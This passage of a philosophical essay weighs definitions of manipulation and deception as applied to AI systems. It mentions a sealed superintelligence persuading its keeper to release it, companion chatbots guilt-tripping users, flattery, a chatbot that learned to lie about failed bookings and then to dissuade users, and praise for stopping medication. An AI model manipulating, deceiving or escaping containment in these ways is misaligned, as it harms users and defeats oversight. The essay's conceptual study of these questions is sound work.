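Tarsney leaves out intentions partly because there is no agreement on whether AI systems have them, but mainly because he is concerned with what happens to people. An AI that can persuade its operators to connect it to other computers is dangerous "regardless of what's going on inside its head". Under his definition, the sealed superintelligence makes a manipulative statement if it persuades its keeper to release it when he would have refused after proper thought. The companion chatbot makes one if its user would have endorsed going to bed on reflection. A video recommender makes no statements of its own, so the definition would need extending to cover it.

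### Honest mistakes and coin tosses

Suppose a chatbot tells a traveller that her last train leaves at 11.40, when it leaves at 11.10. She stays for another drink and misses it. She would not have endorsed staying if she had seen the timetable, so the chatbot's answer was manipulative by Tarsney's definition, though most people would just call it incorrect.

Thormann's 2026 draft, *Defining Strategic AI Deception Through Generalized Propositional Attitudes*, raises a similar objection to Tarsney's parallel definition of deceptive statements. In Thormann's example, a language model has learned from internet forums that there is a seahorse emoji, but none exists. When a user asks, the model says there is one and links to a forum post, which convinces her. By Tarsney's definition the answer is deceptive, though the model has only passed on what it learned. Thormann also objects that the definition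 covers reflexes, such as when a chatbot agrees with everyone because its training penalised disagreement. He thinks strategic deception requires internal states that work like beliefs and desires. The system must in some sense take a claim to be false and aim to get the listener to accept it. He defines these states so broadly that even a thermostat has a few. He concedes that Tarsney was defining deceptive statements, not strategic deception.

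*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) gives a different example, a machine that tosses two coins. One decides whether it will trade on inside information, and the other decides whether it will admit this to the user. A quarter of the time, the machine trades and does not admit it. A definition based only on outcomes would count this as deceit, even though nothing in the machine favours concealment because of its effect on the user. Shkolnikov thinks such definitions can be useful for classifying risks, but are too coarse to explain why a model did something.

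Many researchers still prefer definitions that do not mention intentions. The survey *AI Deception* (2025) defines deception by its effects, but requires that the false belief lead to actions that benefit the system. *A Two-Step, Multidimensional Account of Deception in Language Models* (Dung, 2025) requires that a system be able to produce false beliefs to achieve its own goals. Tarsney's definition does not require that deception serve the system's benefit or goals.

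The objections about mistakes and coin tosses also apply to manipulation. The chatbot that got the train time wrong did not manipulate the traveller, any more than the streak of mud manipulated Jane. If a chatbot tossed a coin to decide whether to wish its users goodnight or tell them it would be lonely, some of them would stay up because of a message it hadn't chosen for its effect on them. Klenk can exclude this case as an accident, but Tarsney has to count it as manipulation.

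But Thormann's requirement that a deceiver take its own claim to be false does not apply to manipulation, because manipulators can believe everything they say. James might have believed every argument for atheism he gave his cousin. The point about reflexes is also weaker for manipulation than for deception. A man who sulks out of habit whenever his wife makes plans without him may be manipulating her, even if he never thinks about what the sulking will achieve.

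Tarsney could reply that he is setting a standard for AI systems to meet, and that the traveller has missed her train whatever caused the mistake. That is a good reason to hold a company to the standard, but the company could fairly object to the word "manipulative".

### Flattery that leads to a good choice

Suppose a man has for months put off seeing a doctor about a mole. A health chatbot tells him, with no grounds, that he is exceptionally intelligent and responsible. He is so pleased that he books an appointment. If he had read everything available about moles and thought it over, he would have endorsed booking one.

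By Tarsney's definition, the flattery is not manipulative with respect to the appointment. Tarsney judges influence by what people choose, not by how they come to choose it, and he does not object if an AI leads people to wise choices without getting them to deliberate. He could still call the statement deceptive about how intelligent and responsible the man is.

On the indifference view, whether the chatbot manipulated the man depends on why it flattered him. If its training rewarded bookings and compliments produced them, it functioned manipulatively even though the man benefited, since Klenk explicitly allows for manipulation that is good for its target. It would not have functioned manipulatively if it had instead reminded him that he kept all his appointments last year, and its makers had designed it to do so because such facts show people that they can follow through.

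The injustice account is harder to apply because it depends on what the man is entitled to. Klenk regards some nudges as small injustices because the people behind them neglect to reveal reasons, but he thinks we may still welcome the results. He would probably say the same about this appointment. But if the man had asked the chatbot to flatter him until he booked, it would be hard to find any injustice. On this account, his decision would then not be manipulated, even though the chatbot still chose its compliments because they worked.

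A week later, the chatbot uses the same compliment to sell him a full-body scan that he does not need and would not want if he thought about it. By Tarsney's definition, the compliment is now manipulative. On the indifference view, it was manipulative both times, because the chatbot used it for the same reason.

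## Is it only a manner of speaking to call a machine manipulative?

Someone who thinks that manipulation requires a mind, and so rejects definitions like Klenk's and Tarsney's, can still find it useful to say that a video app manipulates people. Pepp and her co-authors compare this to the way detectives talk about a crime scene, in their chapter of *The Philosophy of Online Manipulation* (2022), edited by Jongepier and Klenk. If most of the glass from a broken window lies outside, detectives say the glass "suggests" that somebody broke the window from indoors, though they don't think the glass has a mind. Features of a crime scene can be as good evidence as a witness's testimony, so it helps to talk about the scene as if it were a witness. Similarly, it may help to talk about a machine as if it were a manipulator, because its effects on people resemble a manipulator's.

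The comparison is harmless in conversation but can cause trouble once rules depend on it. The glass and a neighbour who heard the crash can both help a detective work out what happened, but a lawyer can ask only the neighbour whether she has a grudge, and a court can punish only her for lying. Roth, in *Machine Testimony*, describes a similar problem with evidence that machines produce. Courts have treated it as hearsay, as physical evidence or as part of a human expert's method, and she thinks the result is incoherent and leaves juries without good ways to judge whether a machine is credible.

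### Two people who speak this way

Some people who speak this way are error theorists about machine manipulation. They think "the app manipulated me" is literally false, because manipulators need minds and apps have none. Cappuccio, Sandis and Wyatt, in another chapter of the book, agree that machines cannot manipulate anyone, because it makes no sense to say that a machine does anything intentionally. They accept that people sometimes manipulate others without meaning to, but only by doing something else on purpose, and they say that a sleeping person cannot literally manipulate anyone.

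Others don't think the strict analysis matters. *Alignment of Language Agents* (2021), a paper about how chatbots and similar systems might go wrong, gives the example of a chatbot that makes someone feel bad about himself and implies that choosing one option would confirm the feeling. According to the paper, we can call this behaviour manipulative whether or not the chatbot intends to manipulate, since the aim is to notice it and reduce it where appropriate. The paper concedes that its definition may be too broad.

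These two people would react differently to new evidence. If researchers proved that a companion chatbot forms intentions, the error theorist would have to change her mind about that chatbot, but the other person would not. They would also respond differently to a company that says its software manipulated nobody because it has no mind. The error theorist has to agree, and then explain why the company should still answer for what the software did. The other person can reply that her complaint wasn't about the software's mind.

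People who call machines manipulative may not be speaking loosely. A detective would admit that the glass didn't literally suggest anything, but a user who has lost a night's sleep might insist that the app really did manipulate her. If she does, she isn't speaking loosely, and the error theorist has to say that she is wrong. "It's only a manner of speaking" can therefore be a description of what people mean or advice about what they ought to mean, and the advice could be good even if the description is false.

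### Shorthand for what the makers do

When people say that a letter from the bank threatened them, they mean that the bank did. Cardiff University's article considers whether talk of manipulative algorithms is likewise an imprecise way of saying that designers or companies manipulate us. It often is. For example, if a manager orders a web page that hides the cancel button, a user who says "the website manipulated me" is complaining about the manager.

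The hypothetical engineer at Instagram is a harder case, since her algorithm learned to recommend far-right videos, which she neither wanted nor foresaw. According to the article, it is tempting to say that the algorithm manipulated at least those viewers who found the videos repulsive and kept watching, but much less tempting to say that the engineer did. If the first claim were only shorthand for the second, it would make no sense to accept the first and reject the second.

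A defender of the shorthand might reply that the engineer was negligent, but negligence is not manipulation. She could have tried the algorithm on a few hundred people first, or checked after a week what it was recommending. If she should have done so, she is partly responsible for the result, but only in the way that a builder who fixes a balcony badly may be responsible for a death without having murdered anyone. Baron requires a manipulator to be at least reckless, and the engineer was not, because she never thought of the risk.

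The defender also has to say what the engineer was negligent about. If she was negligent in letting her algorithm manipulate people, then the word still applies to the algorithm, and calling it shorthand explains nothing. If she was negligent only in letting it show people dangerous videos, then the defender has left out the way the algorithm kept people watching something they hated.

Suppose that on the second Monday the engineer looks at the figures, sees what people are watching, and leaves the algorithm running because watch time has gone up. From then on the shorthand is accurate, because she is knowingly using the algorithm to hold people's attention this way. Yet the algorithm is doing what it did the week before, and viewers would notice no difference.

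*Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) describes several ways to attribute a human intention to an AI system. We can look at what its designer or user intended, what the product it belongs to is for, or what effects someone could have foreseen. These approaches lead to different answers for the Instagram algorithm. The engineer intended to match people with their interests, the product may exist to hold their attention, and whether anyone could have foreseen the far-right videos depends on what engineers knew at the time.

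The same paper compares an algorithm that a person uses directly to a hammer used in a murder, where only the person holding it intends to kill. The comparison fits a fraudster who has a chatbot write his messages. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* suggests the term "agentic tool" for a system that pursues goals people give it with some independence, but has no human-like intentions or moral responsibility. This term describes the Instagram algorithm better than the hammer comparison does, because the algorithm, unlike a hammer, selects whom it affects.

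Cappuccio, Sandis and Wyatt think that designers, too, are often the wrong people to blame. They hold that much online manipulation arises from the behaviour of many users, which algorithms amplify without anyone planning the result. They compare an AI system to a waiter in an expensive restaurant who follows instructions to guide a customer towards the bad fish. A regulator should pursue whoever gave the instructions, or whoever bought or cooked the fish. The comparison suits a program that passes on what other people post, but it is less apt for one that learns its own methods. Such a program is more like a waiter who has tried different lines on a thousand diners and found that "we only have one portion left" sells old fish, though nobody told him to say it.

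We can hold the makers responsible without treating the machine as a stand-in for them. If a dog bites a child, its owner may have to pay, even though the dog did the biting. The Cardiff article similarly identifies the algorithm as the manipulator and says that companies should take appropriate precautions before releasing it.

### A human-like model

People say that a thermometer tells them the temperature, or that the washing machine has decided to play pranks. Pepp and her co-authors suggest that talk of manipulative machines may be a similar manner of speaking, useful as far as it helps us predict what the machines will do. *Beyond Anthropomorphism* (2026) traces this idea to Daniel Dennett and Jerry Fodor, who held that attributing mental states to unfamiliar things helps people make useful inferences about them. Someone can use a human-like model of a machine in this way without believing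 that it has mental states, though an interpretationist would say that a good enough model is evidence that it does.

Thinking of a companion chatbot as a person can work well for predicting what it will do. A user who thinks of her chatbot as a clingy partner will expect it to protest when she says goodnight, protest more when she mentions deleting the app, and perhaps bring up something she once told it in confidence. She could well be right, since the chatbot learned to write from text by and about people.

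It works less well for a video recommender. A man who keeps getting far-right videos and decides that the app is trying to radicalise him will expect it to keep showing them whatever he does. Someone who thinks that the app just shows people what they will watch longest would expect the far-right videos to thin out if he let knitting videos play all evening. If the app does choose videos by expected watch time, the second prediction is better. The man's mistake also makes him less likely to fix the problem, because while he believes in a plot he has no reason to try the knitting videos.

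Pepp and her co-authors raise the possibility that human-like models suit algorithms, which tend to reflect how their programmers thought through a problem, but not large organisations. Calling a tobacco company manipulative might then only confuse people, even if its conduct deserves criticism and regulation. The claim about algorithms seems right for programs that somebody wrote step by step. But a trained recommender runs on millions of settings that no programmer chose, while a tobacco company is full of people who hold meetings and make plans, so the company looks easier to understand on the model of a person.

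With chatbots, people may also find it hard to remember that the model is only a model. In the 1960s, users of a simple chatbot called ELIZA credited it with understanding and empathy because of superficial cues. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* suggests that people may do this even when they know they are talking to a program, and compares it to seeing faces in clouds. Grammar may add to the effect. The verb in "ChatGPT says that Paris is the capital of France" encourages readers to picture a speaker, and "the app manipulated me" presumably encourages them to picture a schemer.

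A user who thinks of a chatbot as a scheming partner may also expect it to be capable of shame, as a partner would be. She might spend an hour explaining to it how much its messages hurt her. If its makers trained it to prolong conversations, that hour of conversation is what they trained it to produce.

### Stretching words for living things

Fossa, in *Artificial Agency and the Game of Semantic Extension*, suggests why people use such words. Calling a self-driving car or a recommender a mere tool, like a hammer or a dishwasher, seems to leave something out. So people borrow words for living things, such as "autonomous" or "creative", which may imply too much. The borrowing is natural because designers build these machines to do what living things do. Nobody could design a self-driving car, for example, without thinking about drivers.

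Fossa thinks the important question is whether speakers treat the machine as an imitation of a living thing or as a duplicate. An imitation is like the original in some ways and unlike it in others, and both the similarities and the differences matter. When people use the same word for a machine and a person, they easily forget the differences and may then expect the machine to love or care for them.

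A second danger is that calling machines manipulative changes what the word means when we apply it to people. Fossa worries that we will come to describe human activities by technical standards because these are easier to measure. For manipulation, the standard might be how much longer the influence makes somebody stay. A man who sulks whenever his wife goes out would then score zero if she went out anyway, though she would have good reason to call him manipulative.

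Fossa thinks we can't avoid stretching words, because we have only ordinary language for discussing new machines, and invented terms or inverted commas soon become clumsy. He advises saying what a stretched word leaves out as well as what it captures. For example, someone could say that a recommender manipulates people in the sense that it finds what they can't stop watching, but that it bears them no ill will and would recommend something else if that kept them watching longer. That description would mislead hardly anyone.

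A loose use of a word may also become literal if it lasts long enough. "Computer" was once a job title for a person who did calculations. "Manipulate" comes from the Latin word for hand, and people used it for handling objects before they used it for handling one another. In 1950, in a passage that Fossa quotes, Alan Turing predicted that by the end of the century people would speak of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted. People could come to speak of machines manipulating in the same way. But Fossa denies that usage alone shows that a word is well chosen, since people also use words carelessly, and Turing himself thought it absurd to settle whether machines think by an opinion poll.

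### A useful pretence

Someone can also call YouTube's recommender manipulative without imagining that it has a mind. Pepp and her co-authors suggest that the speaker may be pretending that the recommender is subject to the standards we apply to one another, so that people will ask what harm it does, who is responsible for that harm and how to prevent it. The law similarly treats a company as a person so that customers can sue it.

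The pretence that a machine manipulates is most useful when people can see the harm but don't know who is responsible. Instagram users who dislike how the engineer's algorithm has affected their evenings can complain about it immediately, without first finding out which team chose watch time as the measure of interest.

Calling a machine manipulative misleads people if the blame stays with the machine. The Netflix documentary *The Social Dilemma* portrayed social media algorithms as smug young men at computer terminals who discuss how to get a user called Ben to log in and share things. Cappuccio, Sandis and Wyatt quote a reviewer's objection that this makes it easy to see the technology as wilfully controlling. They think that blaming technology makes it a scapegoat and hides problems in society itself. Blaming an algorithm could also suit a company, which can replace that algorithm in its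 next update. The same worry applies to proposals to redesign the concept of manipulation.

The pretence also needs limits. Icy steps hurt people too, but nobody suggests pretending they are wicked. Presumably the recommender is a better candidate because it affects what people want and believe. But then the pretence applies only where there is a real similarity to human manipulators, and a defender of an influence-based account will say that this similarity makes the recommender manipulative, with no need to pretend. Pepp and her co-authors admit there seems to be no good way to know in advance how productive the pretence will be in a given case. It may therefore be better for starting an investigation than for finishing one, because a regulator who wants to fine a company has to point to something that actually happened, such as the app giving users false information about how to cancel.

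### Whom do users blame?

For *The Siren Song of LLMs*, Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 34 regular chatbot users about replies that the researchers considered manipulative or deceptive. The participants were between 18 and 29, and most lived in the United States or China. Each read eleven pairs of replies. In every pair, one reply was neutral and the other contained what the researchers call a dark pattern, a term designers use for web pages that mislead or pressure people. The interviewers did not reveal this beforehand, but asked whether anything felt manipulative or deceptive and, if so, who was responsible.

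Of the 34 participants, 31 recognised a chatbot's reply as manipulative when it recommended particular products to a user who had asked which colour of light would help him sleep. Only 17 recognised excessive flattery. The paper's overall figures are harder to use, because it reports that participants recognised 310 of the 374 dark patterns, or about nine each, but also gives an average of about 7.5.

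Participants differed on whether the company and its developers, the model itself or the users were responsible, and they often described the responsibility as shared or unclear. If "the chatbot is manipulative" were always shorthand for a complaint about its makers, we would expect participants to blame only the makers. But the researchers list the model, the company and the user as examples of possible answers, so some participants may have named the model only because the question suggested it. People can also blame something without thinking that it acted, as hikers blame the fog for getting them lost. One participant said that a chatbot was "making things up to look authoritative". We can't tell from his answer whether he believed that it had this purpose or just found this a handy way to describe what it did.

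Another reply is that thinking of a chatbot as a person can hide manipulation as well as expose it, because people may see a kind friend as easily as a manipulator. In one example, a user announces that he has stopped taking his medication, and the chatbot tells him how proud it is of him. One participant found this "heart-warming".

Shi and colleagues attribute the chatbots' manipulative qualities to design and training, not to any intent on the chatbots' part. They include patterns that nobody intended, because outsiders often can't tell whether a company planned what its chatbot does. The young, frequent users in their study differ on who is to blame, but the study is too small to show how common each view is.

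### Should we drop the word?

An error theorist might conclude that we would do better to stop calling machines manipulative. Pepp and her co-authors doubt this, but they do not rule out that such talk belongs to a bad folk theory of morality. We could instead name the harms directly, by saying that an app made a teenager lose three hours of sleep or that a chatbot made its user feel guilty for no reason.

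Klenk's point that people evolved to notice cheats does little to show that ordinary speakers are right about machines, so it is weak evidence against such an error theory. He expects this skill to work mainly in settings like those in which it evolved, and those settings had no recommender systems. The reactions of ELIZA's users also suggest that people tend to see too much mind in machines.

Barnhill has a different reason for setting the word aside, and it does not depend on whether machines have minds. She proposed a definition of manipulation in 2014, but in a 2022 chapter on political influence online she advises philosophers not to dwell on whether a given influence really is manipulation. They are unlikely to agree on a definition, and bringing different ones to a policy debate may only add to the confusion. The answer would also matter little for policy, because people need to know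 what is wrong with an influence, who should prevent it and how, and an influence can be manipulative and still be permissible.

Her third reason is that a strict definition may exclude cases that deserve attention. If manipulation has to be hidden, for example, then a political advertisement that openly stirs up racist fears is not manipulative. Barnhill says that dropping the advertisement from the discussion because a journalist used the wrong word for it would be "a kind of practical ethics malpractice". She would rather ask plainer questions, such as whether the influence is covert or misleading, whether it plays on a weakness, and whether it stirs up emotions that don't fit the facts. She also wants people to consider effects on whole systems. Fake accounts can make a candidate seem more popular than she is, which may then make her more popular, so they can distort an election even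 if no single post does any voter much harm.

Much of this is persuasive, particularly the third reason. Whether a chatbot meets someone's definition of manipulation should not decide whether anyone investigates it. But naming the harms is not enough, because people also object to how the harm comes about. A good novel may keep someone up for the same half hour as a companion chatbot, but she won't feel that the novelist has wronged her. She objects to the way the chatbot kept her there. Barnhill can agree, since her questions cover the features of an influence as well as the damage it does.

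But each of those features often looks innocent on its own. A surprise party is covert, a charity's appeal may make people feel guilty, and a dentist's reminder may play on their fears. The problem with the chatbot is that it makes the user feel guilty without good reason, perhaps because guilt keeps her in the conversation. People already call combinations like this "manipulation". If they stopped using the word, they would soon need another, and philosophers would argue about how to define it too.

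Barnhill's method also depends on people continuing to use the word, because she says that charges of manipulation help to show which influences we should look into. A user can make the charge as soon as something about the app feels wrong, but answering Barnhill's questions requires finding out how the app works. Her argument therefore gives us good reason to treat "it manipulated me" as a complaint to investigate rather than a verdict, but little reason to stop people from saying it.

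## Which concept of manipulation would serve us best?

Someone who says that an app manipulated her may have in mind a concept that requires an intention, one that doesn't, or no definite concept at all. Philosophers could ask which concept of manipulation people ought to have, instead of trying to find out which one they do have. *Technology as Driver for Morally Motivated Conceptual Engineering* (Veluwenkamp, Capasso and colleagues, 2022) points out that new technologies make it uncertain where moral concepts apply, and that sometimes the right response is to revise the concepts. Pepp and her co-authors find this approach the most promising of the three they consider, though they do not claim to have shown that it is right.

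### What is the point of having a concept?

Haslanger (2000), in *Gender and Race*, distinguishes three things a person might want to know when she asks "What is gender?" She might want to know what people's existing concept is, which she can find out by reflecting on cases. She might want to know what kinds of people the word picks out, which may take research. Or she might want to know why we need the concept, and which concept would best meet that need. Haslanger first called this last project "analytical", but was calling it "ameliorative" by the time she reprinted the paper in her 2012 book *Resisting Reality*.

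Haslanger wanted concepts of gender and race that would help in the fight against injustice. On her definition, a woman is, roughly, someone whom society systematically subordinates in some respect, and whom it marks out for this treatment by bodily features, real or imagined, that people take as evidence of a female's role in reproduction. A female whom nobody subordinated would not be a woman in this sense. Haslanger accepts this, and says that feminism should aim for a day when there are no more women, though there would still be females. She doesn't regard the unsubordinated female as a counterexample, because she was looking for a category that would help explain why inequalities between females and males persist, rather than trying to describe how people use the word.

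She thinks there are limits on how theorists may redefine ordinary words. A new concept can keep the old name if it keeps the old concept's central functions, for example by helping to explain the same core phenomena. The change also has to be politically acceptable, which depends on its goals and effects.

Thomasson's *A Pragmatic Method for Conceptual Ethics* develops this idea into a method. The first step is to find out what a concept already does, which she compares to taking apart a piece of malware. An engineer can see what the program does without knowing who wrote it or why. Similarly, we can ask what a concept lets people do that they could not do as well without it. The answer may be unwelcome, since some racial terms mainly served to make oppression seem scientific. The next step is to decide what the concept should do from now on, and the last is to design a concept that does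 it. For instance, one function of the concept of marriage is to give certain close relationships legal protection. Thomasson argues that the concept serves this function better now that it includes same-sex couples.

### From purposes to a definition

Thomasson has a child with a nut allergy, and her example shows how our purpose can determine which concept we should use. She needs to keep the child away from food that could kill within minutes. A concept that covered whatever people call a nut would include coconuts and doughnuts but leave out almonds and cashews. The biological concept of a tree nut predicts allergic reactions far better, so she should choose that one. She might still have to check for drawbacks. For example, a babysitter who has never heard of the category will need a list.

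For manipulation, the same procedure would be to list the concept's legitimate purposes, see how well each candidate serves them, choose one, and then check what else the change would do. The purposes have to be legitimate because not every use someone has for a concept is a reason for others to adopt it. A company that sells companion apps, for example, might like a concept so narrow that none of its products could count as manipulative.

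Klenk compares definitions of manipulation to searchlights, because each brings some things into view and leaves others in the dark. Researchers who define manipulation as hidden influence will look for concealed tactics and may never study guilt trips. The definition also affects what engineers build. A company that only has to avoid hidden influence can comply by adding a notice that its chatbot chooses messages to keep people talking, but one that has to avoid clouding people's judgement may have to train the chatbot differently.

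Philosophers have traditionally judged a definition of manipulation by whether it fits every case and nothing else. Klenk describes a broader standard that also considers moral and practical effects, but he says that nobody has settled how much weight these should have, and he doubts that anyone yet has a theory of how to choose. *Truth and Ethics in a Pragmatist Functional Metaphysics*, a reply to a later book of Thomasson's, raises the related "standards problem" of how to identify a concept's functions and assess them properly. People who disagree about what the concept of manipulation is for may therefore follow the same steps and choose different definitions.

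### Influence that keeps coming back

Pepp and her co-authors want a concept of manipulation that helps people identify and prevent harmful influence. They also want it to pick out things that are likely to keep influencing people in this way, and to exclude things that do so once by chance.

A consumer agency might receive two hundred complaints from people who failed to cancel a subscription. Half misread a page because a faulty update had hidden part of the text. The other half used a website whose software had tested several pages and kept the one on which the fewest people managed to cancel. The company with the faulty page needs to repair it only once. But if the agency bans the page that the software chose, the software may soon find another that prevents just as many cancellations. Similarly, when Williams and colleagues stopped rewarding their chatbot for lying about failed bookings,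 it learned to talk users out of booking instead.

This is why the explanatory condition, which requires a feature to be there partly because it tends to bypass people's reasoning, serves the two purposes better. It points the agency to the testing software and excludes the faulty update, just as it excludes the mud that Jane took for a crack and the stranger who reminded Daniel of his former partner.

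But harmful influence can also recur when the condition is not met. A badly worded question on a tax form might lead thousands of people to overpay every year, even though nobody wrote it to mislead them and the tax office doesn't keep it for that effect. Rewriting that question could prevent more harm than catching a con man. So the condition is better at identifying influence that resists correction than influence that recurs. Once someone points out the confusing question, the tax office has no reason to keep it, whereas the subscription software will drop any page that makes cancelling easier. It is useful to have a special word for harmful influence that persists because it works, since correcting one instance is seldom enough.

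Another purpose of the concept is to help people notice power they might otherwise miss. In her chapter of *The Philosophy of Online Manipulation*, Barnhill discusses a point the political theorist Robert Goodin made in 1980. Political scientists who study power tend to look for conflicts and see who wins, but a manipulator may get his way without any conflict.

None of these purposes gives us an obvious reason to ask what the manipulator intended. Allen Wood was writing about coercion when he called a broader concept "more interesting", so his remark does not settle whether the concept of manipulation should leave intentions out.

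### Are machines easier to regulate than minds?

Pepp and her co-authors also argue that the concept should leave out intentions because machines are better targets of regulation than minds. A regulator can order a company to stop rewarding its recommender for what people watch after midnight, and can test the recommender a month later, but no one can order a salesman to stop wanting his commission.

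The law seldom tries to change what the salesman wants, though. It forbids him to lie about the car and fines him if he does, which works because he understands the rule and wants to avoid the fine. A recommender can't understand a rule or fear a fine, so a regulator has to deal with the company's managers, who can do both. The regulator also doesn't need to call a machine manipulative in order to control it, just as a safety inspector can close a lift simply because it is dangerous.

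The argument works better as advice about what a rule should say. If a company breaks the rule only when somebody there intends to manipulate users, its managers have a reason not to find out why their software is so effective. Extending the rule to recklessness would cover managers who suspected the software was manipulating users and carried on, but not those who had no idea. A rule about what the software does to people would give all managers a reason to test it before release. An influence-based concept of manipulation could help describe what such a rule forbids.

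### Is influence easier to judge than motive?

Their other argument is that we can judge influence more easily than motive. Yet courts judge people's intentions every day. If a man says the fire in his shop was an accident, a jury can ask why he doubled his insurance and took the family photographs home the week before. Investigators may likewise find a message in which a manager asks for a cancellation page that nobody can get through. Courts sometimes misjudge intent, but the law still relies on it.

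Researchers have started to look for intentions in machines by similar means. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) summarises a definition by Ward and co-authors that depends only on what an agent would choose. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if that outcome is its reason for choosing one action over another, so if the outcome were going to happen anyway, the agent would find the other action just as good.

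To apply this to a companion chatbot that answers goodbyes with guilt trips, researchers could tell it that the user is waiting for a taxi and will stay for half an hour whatever it writes. If it is then just as likely to wish her a good night as to guilt-trip her, that is evidence that it used guilt to keep her there. If it still uses guilt, it may have some other aim, or it may only be repeating a familiar line.

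*CogManip* (2026), a test of manipulation in longer conversations, has rules for comparing a model's written reasoning with what it tells the user. One rule covers a model that plans in its reasoning not to compromise, then refuses to admit any limits to its position after the user points out a mistake. Such reasoning may not reflect what really produces a reply, as Williams and colleagues warned, but it still gives us more access than we have to a salesman's thoughts.

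It can also be hard to tell whether an influence is manipulative. Klenk's example is "you promised to give it to me!", which might be a manipulative guilt trip or a fair reminder. He thinks we are unlikely to classify such a sentence reliably without considering the motive behind it or how it came about. The explanatory condition addresses this by making the classification depend on how the sentence came about, but investigators then have to find that out, which De Freitas and colleagues could not do for the companion apps.

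Pepp and her co-authors therefore lose part of the advantage they hoped to gain. A concept based only on influence is easier to apply than one that requires an intention, but it also includes the mud. To exclude the mud, they have to ask why the influence is there, and that requires evidence about causes, which may be as hard to get as evidence about intentions.

Another advantage of studying machines is that their training can be repeated with one change. A company can train two copies of a chatbot, reward only one of them for long conversations, and see which one protests when people say goodbye. We can't repeat a salesman's upbringing in this way. Such experiments are expensive, and a regulator would need the power to demand them. The quickest way to explain why a person said something is often to work out what they were trying to do, so the argument for ignoring motive is weaker for human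 manipulators than for machines.

### Blame, consent and warnings

People also use the concept for purposes that Pepp and her co-authors treat only lightly, such as blame. *Design for values and conceptual engineering* (Veluwenkamp and van den Hoven, 2023) discusses the philosopher Miranda Fricker's view that the purpose of blame is to get a wrongdoer to see what he did partly from the other person's point of view, and so to change his reasons for acting. If Tonya tells Irving that he manipulated her, he may understand for the first time what his sulking is like for her, and he can show her that he understands by apologising.

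For blame and apology, we need a concept of manipulation that applies to someone who was trying to get their way and should have shown more concern. A recommender cannot see anything from its user's point of view. A chatbot can write a moving apology, but if its training rewarded long conversations, it may write one because apologies keep people talking.

Another purpose is to decide when consent is valid. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, medical ethicists widely believe that manipulation undermines consent, and one of the earliest long philosophical discussions of manipulation appeared in a 1986 book on informed consent. Suppose a hospital chatbot was rewarded in training for signing patients up to a drug trial. It falsely tells a patient that people who refuse usually regret it, and she signs because she is frightened. To decide whether her consent is valid, the hospital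 needs to know how the message affected her judgement, but not whether the chatbot had a plan.

But the source of her fear does seem to matter. If the illness itself had frightened her into signing, most doctors would accept her consent, even if she had been just as afraid. The explanatory condition captures this difference, since the illness is frightening for reasons unrelated to whether fear gets people to sign. A misprint that made the drug look ten times safer would also undermine her consent, though it would not meet the condition. But hospitals already have to give patients accurate information, so the concept of manipulation does not need to cover misprints.

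People also need warnings. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) proposes an interface that exposes the manipulative tactics of language models to their users. Such a warning is useful whether or not the model intends anything, just as a "wet floor" sign is useful even if nobody meant to spill the water. A warning also has to come during the conversation, when there is no time to investigate how the company trained its chatbot. But the concept behind the warnings must not be too broad, because people soon stop reading a warning that appears under every message.

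### Five concepts compared

The table, which is original to this text, compares five concepts of manipulation that philosophers have proposed. Some of these philosophers would dispute its ratings. It assumes that all four machines cloud people's judgement, and that this effect partly explains what the machines do. Training or trial and error shaped the recommender, the advertising algorithm and the companion chatbot, and no person planned their tactics. The last two rows add the mud that misled Jane and the version of the night-time loan advertisement in which the borrowers were happy with their decision.

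| | Baron: intention and too little concern | Susser and colleagues: hidden influence | Klenk: indifference to revealing reasons | Wood: effect alone | Pepp and co-authors: effect and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preventing harm that resists correction | Poor | Poor | Fair | Fair | Good |
| Blame and apology | Good | Fair | Fair | Poor | Poor |
| Validity of consent | Poor | Fair | Poor | Fair | Good |
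| Warning people | Poor | Fair | Poor | Good | Fair |
| Does it cover the sealed superintelligence? | Disputed | Disputed | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The video recommender? | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The advertising algorithm? | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The companion chatbot? | Disputed | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The mud? | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| The loan advertisement? | No | No | Yes | No | No |

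Baron's concept is the best for blame and apology because it describes a fault in someone who could have behaved better. It does badly on prevention because it leaves out the recommender and the advertising algorithm, which influence people a great deal without intending to. It also doesn't help much with consent or warnings, where the effect on the target matters more than anyone's intentions. The superintelligence and the chatbot are disputed cases because philosophers disagree about whether such machines have intentions and whether they owe anyone concern.

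The hidden-influence concept also requires an intention, so it does not cover the recommender or the advertising algorithm. It excludes the companion chatbot regardless of intention, because the user can see the attempt to make her feel guilty. The concept is somewhat useful for warnings, because people most need to hear about influence they cannot see, and for consent, because hidden influence can undermine a decision. It gives us grounds to blame the psychiatrist if he secretly planned to reach depressed people at their worst hours, but not a husband who sulks openly.

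Klenk's concept covers all four machines. It can also support blame, because a person who doesn't care whether he shows someone good reasons may deserve criticism. But it covers the loan advertisement too, even though those borrowers gave valid consent. An agency that used this concept would need another way to pick out the harmful cases, and an app that used it to decide when to warn people would put a warning under nearly every advertisement.

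Wood's concept is the best for warnings because a warning is useful to a person about to make a mistake, whatever the cause. For prevention, it helps us identify the harm, but not which sources will resist correction. It also fails to distinguish the drug trial patient's fear of her illness from the fear that the chatbot stirred up. And it is poor for assigning blame, since mud can have the same effect as a liar but can't be blamed for it.

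The explanatory condition that Pepp and her co-authors add makes the concept of manipulation somewhat less useful for warnings, because the evidence about causes usually comes too late, but it makes the concept suitable for prevention and consent. The concept remains poor for assigning blame, because we can know exactly why a message is there without finding anyone at fault.

If preventing harm matters most, Pepp and her co-authors have the best of the five concepts. Someone who mainly wants to know whom to blame should prefer Baron's. We might use both, depending on the situation. Veluwenkamp and van den Hoven mention the philosopher Kevin Scharp, who thinks the ordinary concept of truth is inconsistent and proposes replacing it in certain theoretical work but keeping it in everyday talk. Similarly, a regulator could adopt the explanatory concept while couples keep using Baron's in their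 arguments.

But a company's customers who heard the regulator's verdict would probably assume that somebody had schemed against them. It would be clearer to use the explanatory concept in both settings and treat blame as a separate question. Investigators can establish why a plane crashed before a court decides whether anyone was at fault. Similarly, a user could say that the recommender manipulated her and leave open whether anyone at the company had done wrong.

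### What else would the new concept do?

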